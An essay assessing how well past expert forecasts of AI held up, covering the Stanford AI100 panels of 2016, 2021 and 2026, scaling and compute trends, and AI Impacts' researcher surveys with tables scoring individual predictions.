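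For the elderly, the panel expected an "explosion" of cheap sensors, better hearing aids and devices that would help with cooking. Much of this is happening. Watches that detect a fall and call for help have been on sale since 2018, and in 2024 the FDA authorised software that turns Apple earphones into hearing aids. The panel thought robots might also help with dressing and using the toilet, but only if they became good enough at handling objects. Robots are not yet good enough, and needing help with these tasks is what most often forces people to pay a carer or leave home.

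### Schools

The panel forecast that tutoring software and other AI would spread significantly in classrooms and homes. It thought schools had been slow to adopt AI because they lacked money and good evidence that it helped students learn.

Students avoided both obstacles by using free chatbots. More than 80% of American high-school and college students now use AI for schoolwork, according to Stanford HAI. Only half of middle and high schools have a policy on AI, and 6% of teachers say the policies are clear. Most of the growth happened without the link to face-to-face teaching that the panel had set as a condition.

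The panel also had a different product in mind: tutors built for one subject, which give a hint when a student gets stuck on a maths problem. A chatbot can give a hint too, but it can just as easily do the homework, so heavy use is weak evidence that students are learning more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes, in its chapter on the economy, recent evidence that relying on AI a lot may slow how people develop skills.

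Online courses became part of education at every level, as the panel expected, but the biggest push came from the 2020 pandemic, which the panel did not foresee. In 2022 more than half of American college students took at least one course online.

The forecast for virtual reality has fared worse. The panel expected that students would soon use headsets to explore past and fictional worlds as readily as to study anatomy. Google closed Expeditions, its virtual field-trip app for schools, in 2021, and headsets are still unusual in ordinary lessons. The panel's safest education forecast was that computers would not fully replace human teachers, and there is no sign that they will by 2030.

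### Policing

The panel wrote that the typical North American city would "rely heavily" on AI for public safety by 2030. Its examples included drones, surveillance cameras that detect unusual events, and predictive policing, which uses past crime data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them.

The forecasts about police cameras and drones are on course. The police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, and hundreds of other American forces now have drones. Thousands of communities have cameras that read number plates and check them against lists of wanted cars. There has also been resistance, such as San Francisco's 2019 ban on its police using facial recognition.

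Some of the first cities to try predictive policing later cut back on it or banned it. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, the best-known program, in 2020. Santa Cruz, where PredPol was based, banned predictive policing the same year. Critics argued that software trained on police records sends officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrol most, where they then record more crime. The panel had foreseen this danger but hoped that careful use would reduce bias, because programs are easier to audit than people.

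In one such audit, The Markup, an American news site, checked more than 23,000 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than one in 200 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. The company closed at the end of 2023.

Other police forces still use software to decide where to patrol, and the panel used the term "predictive policing" loosely. It called CompStat, the New York police's system for tracking crime figures, the first tool "pointing toward predictive policing". If software of that kind counts, many cities already rely on it. But the panel specifically mentioned predicting when and where crimes would happen and who might commit them, and typical cities are not on track to rely heavily on such predictions.

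### Work, poor communities and entertainment

The panel forecast that in the near term AI would replace "tasks rather than jobs". The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's index supports this so far, since overall employment figures show no large job losses. However, a third of organisations expect AI to shrink their workforce in the coming year. Employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 has also fallen nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has kept growing. Other causes, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, may have contributed to the fall.

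The case of the young developers also shows a weakness in the distinction between tasks and jobs. A senior developer who hands simple coding to AI can spend more time on design. But a beginner's job may be mostly simple coding, so a company that automates it may hire fewer beginners. The panel came close to this point when it observed that software had already automated parts of first-year lawyers' work.

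When it discussed poor communities, the panel mostly described work already under way, such as models that help agencies find children at risk of lead poisoning. Its only forecast was that AI "could" help meet these communities' needs if funders made them a priority. A single successful project would confirm that forecast, and it could still be true if there were none.

The panel's forecasts for entertainment were among its best. It expected conversations with machines to be limited at first but to become "progressively more human-like". It also expected amateurs to get better tools for making high-quality music and other content. By 2024 people could generate a song or a short video by typing a description.

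### What the panel left out

The panel knew that researchers were working on open-ended conversation, and it suggested that doctors might have assistants they could talk to freely. But it assumed engineers would build each system for one purpose, so it missed that the same model would also serve students, lawyers and programmers.

Programming was not among the panel's eight areas, but it became one of the main uses of AI. Computing and mathematics tasks made up close to 40% of the use of Anthropic's model Claude throughout 2025. Stanford HAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year.

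The panel mentioned theorem proving only as a method that researchers were paying less attention to. It thought people would concentrate on what machines did less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". In 2025 a Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by late 2026 AI was solving research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But the new models have odd gaps, and when the index came out in April 2026, the best one could read an analog clock correctly only about half the time.

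The panel also gave no indication of how fast people would adopt such a product. According to the index's headline figure, generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure comes from a US survey of people aged 18 to 64, though it could easily be mistaken for a global one.

The index also gives a Microsoft figure of 28.3% for the United States in the second half of 2025, which ranks it 24th in the world. Microsoft measured use differently. A 2016 forecast that 40% of Americans would be using such tools by 2025 would have been too high by Microsoft's measure and too low by the other.

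The comparison with older technologies depends on the start dates. The index counts from 1981 for the personal computer, when IBM released its first one, from 1995 for the internet, when it opened to commercial traffic, and from 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT appeared. Computers were also expensive in 1981, while a chatbot is free and runs on a phone that most people already own. These differences help explain the rapid adoption of AI, but it was still real. Even by Microsoft's figure, more than a quarter of the population was using AI within about three years.

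Adoption by companies may now slow down. Over the next three years, a net 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

### Counting the results

The table rates 17 of the panel's forecasts outside transport. A "limit" is a forecast that AI will not do something or take it over.

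| Area | Forecast | Kind | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | AI sorts and double-checks scans, making imaging faster and cheaper | Deployment | On course |
| Health | Doctors supervise software that matches symptoms to diseases | Deployment | Too vague to judge |
| Health | Cheap sensors help the elderly at home | Deployment | On course |
| Health | No fully automated radiology | Limit | On course |
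| Robots | Special-purpose robots deliver, clean and guard | Deployment | Too vague to judge |
| Robots | Robots can handle objects in homes around 2025 | Capability | Wrong |
| Robots | Robots stay limited to narrow jobs | Limit | On course |
| Education | AI tutors and tools spread significantly | Deployment | Borne out |
| Education | Online courses become part of every level | Deployment | On course |
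| Education | Virtual reality lessons spread significantly | Deployment | Off course |
| Education | Computers do not fully replace teachers | Limit | On course |
| Poor communities | AI helps meet these communities' needs | Deployment | Too vague to judge |
| Policing | Cities rely heavily on smart cameras and drones | Deployment | On course |
| Policing | Cities rely heavily on predictive policing | Deployment | Off course |
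| Work | AI replaces tasks before whole jobs | Limit | Borne out |
| Entertainment | Conversation with machines becomes more human-like | Capability | Borne out |
| Entertainment | Amateurs get better tools for making music and other content | Capability | Borne out |

Eleven of the 17 forecasts have come true or are on course to, including all four limits, two of the three capability forecasts and five of the ten deployment forecasts. Most of the limits were easy to predict, since few people in 2016 expected teachers to disappear by 2030. The radiology forecast is more impressive because Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in the field, publicly predicted the opposite.

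A more generous judge could reach a very different total from the same facts. This judge would accept note-writing software as a doctor's assistant, the sock-lifting arm as a home robot and CompStat as predictive policing, and would also pass the forecasts about special-purpose robots and poor communities because each has at least a few examples. Only the virtual reality forecast would fail, making the score 16 out of 17.

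A strict judge would ask for proof that AI has made imaging cheaper overall, and for definitions of "heavy" reliance on cameras and "substantial" help for the elderly. The same judge might not count students' chatbots as tutoring, or accept that the forecast about tasks and jobs is settled while beginners are losing work. By that standard, five more forecasts would be too vague to judge, leaving six successes.

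Most of the disagreement is about deployment, where anywhere from one to nine out of ten forecasts could count as successes. The panel could have narrowed that range by stating how many schools, hospitals or police forces it had in mind. Even then, the score would not reflect the panel's failure to foresee general-purpose models, because a judge can rate only the forecasts it made.

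## The Stanford panels of 2021 and 2026

AI100's next two panels answered a list of questions about the state of AI rather than describing life in 2030. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) came out 14 months before ChatGPT, and *AI Goes Mainstream* followed on 10 November 2026. The two panels made few dated forecasts, but their reports show how experts' expectations changed after ChatGPT surprised the field.

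### Questions to ask every five years

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the 2021 panel. It had 17 members, like the first panel, but more of them came from law and the social sciences, and four worked outside North America, up from two. The pandemic kept them from meeting in person. The standing committee, now chaired by Peter Stone, widened the subject from a typical North American city to societies worldwide.

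The committee wanted later panels to answer the same questions because, as Eric Horvitz had pointed out, it takes at least two points to define a line. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021) lists the 12 "standing questions". They include questions about the most important advances in AI, its most pressing dangers, and the prospects for more general AI. Two further questions came from workshops held in 2019, one on using AI to predict people's behavior, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other on AI in caring for people.

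None of the questions includes a year. The panel discussed two goals for 2050, though not as forecasts, in its chapter on open challenges, AI100's *SQ3. What are the most inspiring open grand challenge problems?* One is a team of robots that can beat the football World Cup champions. The other is an "AI Scientist" that makes discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Panel member Hiroaki Kitano had proposed the AI Scientist and helped found the robot football contest.

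Repeating a question makes it easy to see how the panels' views have changed. The 2016 panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The 2021 panel listed mostly social dangers, including disinformation, discrimination in medicine and too much faith in technical solutions. According to Smith, the 2026 panel wrote that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging".

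However, a panel can answer a standing question without making a specific forecast. The 2021 panel wrote that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems". That was true, but "far" could have meant anything from five years to fifty.

### What had changed since 2016

The 2021 panel acknowledged that "optimistic predictions from five years ago" about fully autonomous driving had failed, but didn't mention in that passage that an earlier AI100 panel had made one of them. AI100's *SQ2. What are the most important advances in AI?* explained that driving among people demands exceptional safety, which had proved harder and more expensive to achieve than expected. Self-driving cars were operating in a few places, such as Phoenix, where the weather and roads are easy, and outside Beijing, where remote drivers could take over.

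Robots had improved too. Industrial arms could pick overlapping objects out of a pile at a useful speed, and a humanoid called Atlas could do a backflip. But most types of robot were still confined to laboratories. In medicine, some programs rivalled specialists at reading images. Few hospitals used them, but the panel correctly expected their use to grow.

The panel also praised generative adversarial networks as a major breakthrough. In these, one neural network produces fake images and another tries to spot them, so that both improve. The panel was right that machine-made pictures would matter, but by the end of 2022 the most popular image generators used a different method, called diffusion.

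### Language models a year before ChatGPT

The biggest change was in language. The panel described a "major leap" by models that learn how words follow one another by processing huge amounts of text. The best known was GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. It could produce news stories, poems and computer code that often passed for human work. In one of the panel's examples, GPT-3 had written a natural-sounding product description for a toy that probably couldn't exist.

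Such models were already in use for translation, writing aids and chatbots, and the panel thought they could improve how people interact with AI in different languages. But it thought they lacked deep understanding, which limited their value in sensitive work. It wrote that they were unreliable, "especially in long passages or an interactive setting". In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor of GPT-3. OpenAI had trained the model further using people's ratings of its answers, which made it much better at conversation.

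ChatGPT still made things up, so the panel's criticism remained partly valid. The panel's best remark was that the art of using these models lay in finding cases where "their incomplete mastery still provides value". There turned out to be many such cases, but the panel did not suggest that hundreds of millions of people would soon be using the models.

It had seen evidence that the models would keep improving. The chapter on open challenges cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. They measured a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word, and found that it fell steadily as they used more data, bigger models and more compute, meaning more calculations in training. For compute the relationship was roughly

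L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C the compute. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%.

Someone reading this formula in 2021 could have concluded that the method would become too expensive, because each further 11% reduction in loss costs ten times as much as the last. They could also have concluded that it would keep working, because the improvement had held over a very wide range with no sign of levelling off. The formula predicts loss rather than ability, so nobody could work out from it how low the loss had to be before a model could repair software or explain a contract. This is probably one reason why experts who knew the formula still underestimated its consequences.

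The panel took the cautious view, reporting that many researchers thought major advances would need a better way to transfer learning to new tasks. It added that doing this robustly would "likely require the integration of symbolic and probabilistic reasoning", that is, combining logic with statistics. This claim is too vague to judge, because a language model that runs a program or a proof checker might count as such a combination.

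The panel also wrote that AI would likely remain "very far from human abilities" unless it was more tightly connected to the physical world. This was wrong for mathematics and programming, which models with no bodies now do better than most people.

The panel listed a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a challenge for AI, and a Google model reached that standard four years later. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language for human judges, though the challenge's sponsors had asked for proofs that a computer could check. In a footnote, the panel described another open problem, which was for a computer to find an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way people understand. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had produced with the help of an AI model. The title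 of an article listed on AIhub calls the result "a proof no human can read", which suggests that understanding the proof is now harder than producing it.

### The 2026 panel looks ahead

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the third panel. It had only 12 members, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), an article for the technology site The Next Web. One of them, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, had also sat on the 2021 panel. Three others work in Germany, according to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream* (Winter, 2026). The panel answered the standing questions again and condensed its findings into 12 takeaways.

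The last takeaway is the closest to a forecast. The panel wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026, "even five years ago", and that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us just as much. This forecast runs to 2031, but it would be very hard to score because nobody has defined how surprised people were between 2021 and 2026, and its condition already assumes that progress will stay fast.

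The advice is still useful. An expert who follows it should give wider date ranges and allow for abilities that nobody has listed. The 2016 committee had given its panel a similar warning, but the panel still did not foresee general-purpose models. According to Constantin, the 2026 panel went further and warned that its own findings would be outdated by the time they reached readers.

The panel was more critical about money, concluding that "AI is not yet paying its way." Spending on chips and data centres had surpassed that of earlier investment booms, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, accounted for more than 15% of the rise in American share prices in 2025. Yet the panel found no sign of AI's benefits in national economic statistics or companies' returns.

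This judgement covers only the present, as the word "yet" indicates. National statistics are also poor at detecting early benefits. If a fifth of firms became 2% more productive, the economy would gain about 0.4%, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Companies' returns are a more direct test, but a firm that is still paying for new data centres can look unprofitable even when customers want what it sells. The panel's finding is therefore good evidence that AI had not yet transformed the whole economy, but weaker evidence about whether the investment will eventually pay off.

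The panel's members also argued, in the Financial Times, that people should see the deployment of AI as a collective choice, according to the summary in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026). American voters made such a choice in the week before the report came out, when they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Constantin writes.

### Is scaling meeting its limits?

The first takeaway is about scaling, which means building AI with ever more compute and data. The panel credited scaling with the main advances of the previous five years, but wrote that it was "running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier was moving towards reasoning and inference-time compute. Inference-time compute is the calculation a model does while answering a question rather than while learning. The panel expected the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time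 to reason.

Members of the panel had prior involvement with this question. Sara Hooker, for example, had co-founded a company in 2025 on the view that simply making models bigger was bringing smaller and smaller gains. This is a reason to compare the panel's judgement with measurements from the same period, though it doesn't make the panel wrong.

The research group Epoch AI published two estimates that autumn. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) covered the AI chips sold in each quarter. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimated the world's capacity for running AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. In April, Stanford HAI had given a longer-run figure for computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and colleagues, gave an earlier estimate for algorithms.

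| What is growing | Estimated growth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power behind notable AI models | About 3.3 times a year since 2022 | Stanford HAI |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | About 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026 | Epoch AI |
| Efficiency of algorithms (how much less compute the same result needs) | About 6 times a year | Ho and colleagues |

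The chip sales partly support the panel. If the compute for training grew at the same rate as sales, a tenfold increase would have taken about 15 months at the 2023 pace and would take about 30 months now. Under Kaplan's old formula, each tenfold increase cuts loss by 11%, so developers would have to wait twice as long for each cut. But sales still double every nine months, so growth has only slowed. These figures don't show whether good new data is running short, which is the other half of the panel's claim.

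Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had estimated that GPT-4, the best model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If that is roughly right, some of the best models of 2026 used less than five times as much training compute as GPT-4.

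Kaplan has information about Anthropic's training that outsiders can't easily check, but the estimate by Ho and colleagues points to the same conclusion. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year while compute grows 2.5 times, the combined gain is a factor of 15. Algorithms account for about two-thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to divide a product.

Kaplan and the panel therefore disagree about what drove recent progress, since the panel gave most of the credit to scaling. This may be partly because the panel was covering five years, and the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at the start of that period involved much more compute. They largely agree about the source of further progress, as both emphasise better methods over bigger training runs. They also agree that compute still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research,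 and the move towards reasoning that the panel describes would also use many chips. Epoch AI's figure for agents suggests that this capacity is growing quickly, although Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

### "Running out of road"

On the day the report came out, The Next Web stated the panel's judgement more strongly in its headline, "Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road".

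Running out of road means having to stop, whereas a company that runs into constraints may pay more, slow down or find another way. The headline also left out the second half of the panel's sentence, about the move to reasoning. Constantin restored it in the article, but under the subheading "Scaling hits its limits", which is also firmer than the panel's wording. The full article gave a fair account, but someone who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that AI progress was about to stall.

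The panel had described a problem with scaling, but shortening its finding into a headline changed the claim. Editors with only a dozen words to fill often cut qualifications first to save space, and the headline spreads further than the rest of the article. If the next panel or ministry starts from "running out of road", it will be anchoring on a claim that the experts didn't make.

Other summaries of the same report gave different impressions. Stanford's own article, by Lynch, was titled "The World Has Changed". Eight days later, Wooldridge gave a talk at Stanford. Stanford HAI's advertisement said the talk would close with the 2021 panel's predictions and the question of why people inside the field had underestimated how far scaling would go.

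## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

AI100's panels were small groups that had to agree on a text. In May and June 2016, while the first panel was revising its report, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, was asking hundreds of AI researchers for years and probabilities. She has repeated the survey three times with nearly the same questions. The researchers' numerical answers are much easier to score than a panel's prose. They also show that researchers give very different forecasts when the wording of a question changes slightly, which prose would hide.

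### Who answered

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) went out in summer 2022 to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, and 738 of about 4,271 (17%) replied.

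Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the third survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They added three conferences and a journal, offered $50 for taking part, and heard from 2,778 of the 18,459 people they reached (15%). Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that its results were coming soon.

A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The organisers said little about the survey's content in the invitations, so that researchers with strong views on the future of AI would have no special reason to take part. For the 2023 survey, they also looked up public information on samples of both groups. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't. This could affect the results, because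 researchers at companies see new models first.

In 2016, forecasts varied more with where respondents had studied than with how senior or widely cited they were, which made little difference. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it to take 74.

### From three answers to one date

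The first survey covered human-level AI in general and 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. The 2023 survey covered 39 milestones. The organisers asked when each would be "feasible", which they defined in the later surveys to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each person saw only a few milestones, so some milestones had as few as 24 respondents in 2016, compared with about 250 each in 2023.

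For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of numbers, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The organisers fitted a gamma distribution to them, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. They then averaged everyone's curves:

F(t) = (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the chance, according to person i's curve, that the milestone will be feasible within t years, and n is the number of people. The published date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

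In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When he used curves that matched every point exactly, though, the combined forecast hardly changed.

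How the answers are averaged matters more, because the mean and median can differ widely. If five people put the chance of something by 2040 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the mean is 31% and the median is 5%. Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the 2023 answers about automating every job. For 2040 and 2060, most people gave very low probabilities and a few gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers split into one group near zero and another near certainty, so an average that falls between the groups matches almost no one's view.

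### Asking for a year or for a probability

The organisers gave a random half of the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, as in the example above. They gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. The two halves should produce roughly the same curve, but in all three published surveys the people given fixed years expected AI later.

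In 2023, researchers asked for the year when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task gave a median answer of 20 years away. Those asked for the chance of this happening within 20 years said 30%, and they gave 50% only for 40 years. Curves fitted to the answers put the 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

The effect also appears in questions about ordinary work. Researchers asked about the year 2043 put the chance that machines could replace shop assistants by then at 50%. Of those asked instead to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% said 2043 or later.

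Nobody has established the cause, or which wording gives more accurate forecasts. The years printed on the form may act as anchors, as the number from a wheel of fortune did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Someone who sees "50 years" may take it as a hint that 50 years is a plausible timescale. The organisers average the forecasts from the two halves.

Asking researchers how likely an AI milestone is by a fixed year, such as 2030, produces later forecasts than asking them to name a year. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked when the chance of machines outperforming people at every task would reach 10% gave 2028. Those who were asked for the chance by particular years put it at 10% only in 2033. A report on 2030 could therefore put the chance above or below 10%, depending only on the wording of its question.

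This also makes comparing reports risky. If one report gives an event a 30% chance by a certain year and another names that year as the date by which the event has a 50% chance, the two may seem to contradict each other, although similar experts could have supplied both. A panel could measure the effect by asking each half of its members a different version of the question. AI100's 2016 panel gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell how much its instructions affected its forecasts, but its forecasts about self-driving cars were certainly not too cautious.

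### All tasks or all jobs

The organisers also asked about human-level AI in two ways, defining it as the point when machines can do either every task or every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the combined forecasts reported by Grace and colleagues.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
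| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All jobs, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All jobs, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The dates respondents gave for a 50% chance that machines can do all jobs are between 69 and 104 years later than those for all tasks. This makes little sense, because a job is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. In the 2016 survey, respondents put the automation of all tasks 45 years away, but the automation of AI researchers' own job 80 to 124 years away, depending on where they had studied.

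80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may have pictured people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after machines became better at everything. But the later surveys told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, and to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt.

The order of the questions is another possible cause. Before giving a date for the automation of all jobs, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that is particularly hard to automate may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. In 2023, they most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially fast.

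An easier definition should produce an earlier date, and it did when Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the experts gave even odds of one by around 2040 to 2050. Questions about jobs can still produce late dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert on a spring 2026 panel gave 2050 as the year when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century.

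Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only its date for tasks (2047), one also gave its date for jobs (2116), and 13 gave neither. Readers therefore mostly see the earlier date, and any later panel that anchors on the survey will probably start from it. He suggests counting both sets of answers equally, which gives 2073 when he also uses medians instead of means. That date still leaves out a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of experts put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

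### Scoring the 2016 milestones

For 21 of the 32 milestones in the first survey, the date by which researchers gave even odds of success fell before the end of 2026. The table rates these 21 on the five-point scale, treating that date as the deadline. Most of the results up to 2023 come from *Through a Glass Darkly* by the writer Scott Alexander, who relied on three judges.

| Milestone | Even-odds date | What happened | Rating |
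|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | AI had not done so by 2023. | Wrong |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019. | Borne out |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots later folded clothes in demonstrations, but slowly. | Wrong |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but took its data directly from the game. | Wrong |
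| Learn to sort much longer lists than in training | 2022 | The judges accepted ChatGPT in 2022. | Borne out |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2023 | AI had not done so by mid-2023. | Wrong |
| Answer factual questions: simple, open-ended and disputed (three milestones) | 2023–2026 | ChatGPT did all three in 2022. | Borne out |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2024 | Software did this in 2022. | Borne out |
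| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Chatbots could do this for most major languages by then. | Borne out |
| Run telephone banking without annoying customers more than people do | 2024 | Banks use AI for some calls, but have no agreed test of annoyance. | Too vague to judge |
| Write simple programs in the language Python | 2024 | AI did this in 2021. | Borne out |
| Build any LEGO set from the instructions | 2024 | No general-purpose robot could do this in time. | Wrong |
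| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the standard human scores in 2020, but only on the usual 57 games. | Too vague to judge |
| Read a text aloud so that experts can't tell it from a voice actor | 2025 | Synthetic voices fool many listeners, but nobody defined an expert. | Too vague to judge |
| Recognise a new object after seeing one picture | 2025 | Models can often do this, but may have seen the object in training. | Too vague to judge |
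| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups | By 2026 | AI did this in 2021. | Borne out |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2026 | Chatbots did this by 2023. | Borne out |
| Translate speech in a language learned from subtitled films | 2026 | No well-known system has tried it in this form. | Too vague to judge |
| Explain a program's moves in a game to a lay person | 2026 | The judges accepted ChatGPT in 2022. | Borne out |

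Eleven of the 21 forecasts came true in time, five didn't, and five are too vague to judge. A well-calibrated group would get about half right, so 11 is almost exactly what it would get. Counting the five vague ones as successes would bring the total to 16, suggesting the researchers were a little too cautious.

Some of the failures are less certain because the forecasts were about when tasks would be "feasible". A rich laboratory might have beaten the best Angry Birds players years ago if it had put a team on the problem for a year, but laboratories had little reason to do so. Laundry is a clearer failure, because many well-funded companies have tried to build robots that can do housework.

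### Laundry before mathematics

The researchers were much worse at predicting the order. They expected robots to fold laundry around the start of 2022, about two and a half years before AI could write a simple Python program and four years before it could write a good school essay. Programs and essays came first, and robots still fail at most household tasks. AI met all the text milestones that can be judged on time, but missed both of the physical ones that were due, laundry and LEGO.

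The biggest misses were in mathematics. The researchers gave AI an even chance by about 2050 of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, compared with a best human score of 90.

They expected that AI would not routinely produce and prove theorems worthy of a top journal on its own until about 2060. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). More results at this level followed within months. The forecast was more than thirty years too late, at least for proving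 such theorems.

Someone who used the 2016 survey to plan for the next decade would have prepared laundries and toy factories for automation well before mathematics departments, and the near-perfect count of successes would have done little to help them.

### Were the experts about right?

In 2023 Alexander concluded that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had got the pace of AI "just right". Their forecasts were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the range of dates they were 90% sure of. He was especially impressed that they had expected AI to write good history essays in 2023, the year in which he judged that it could.

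That match depends on how the question was worded. Alexander's dates appear to come from the respondents who had to name a year. When Grace and colleagues combined both halves of the sample, the date for essays was 2026, and AI reached that milestone about three years earlier.

He also made his count too early to include the largest errors. The mathematics milestones were forecast for 2050 and 2060, so in 2023 he couldn't yet count those forecasts as wrong. His verdict still holds for the average pace, since about half the milestones that are now due were reached in time. But it doesn't hold for the individual forecasts, because people who are too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about mathematics can get the average right without knowing much about either.

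Alexander thought much less of the 2022 survey. It repeated some milestones that AI had already reached, and respondents predicted that these were still years away. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus did. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which respondents had thought would take between four and ten years. The correlation between the expected and actual order of the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

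One explanation is that people name a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Always answering "in about six years" would have seemed accurate in 2016 but not in 2022. Alexander tested this explanation by comparing the two surveys. If respondents had kept to their original dates, the forecasts wouldn't have moved. If they had only repeated the same number of years, the forecasts would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

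The 2022 respondents now deserve more credit than he gave them, at least for one forecast. In his figures, they moved their forecast for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027, only two years after AI reached that level. Before ChatGPT existed, they also moved their forecast for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, which was still 11 years too late but much closer.

AI Impacts concedes that researchers' forecasts are "inconsistent and unreliable" but argues that policymakers must guess about the future anyway, and that informed guesses are better than unstated ones. The scores give this some support, since a minister who took the survey seriously in 2016 would have expected AI that could write essays and code within ten years, which few people outside the field were predicting.

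### Always twenty years away

Researchers questioned such dates before Grace's surveys began. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s. The predictions most often put it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of old predictions that had already failed. They concluded that experts had little special ability to forecast AI.

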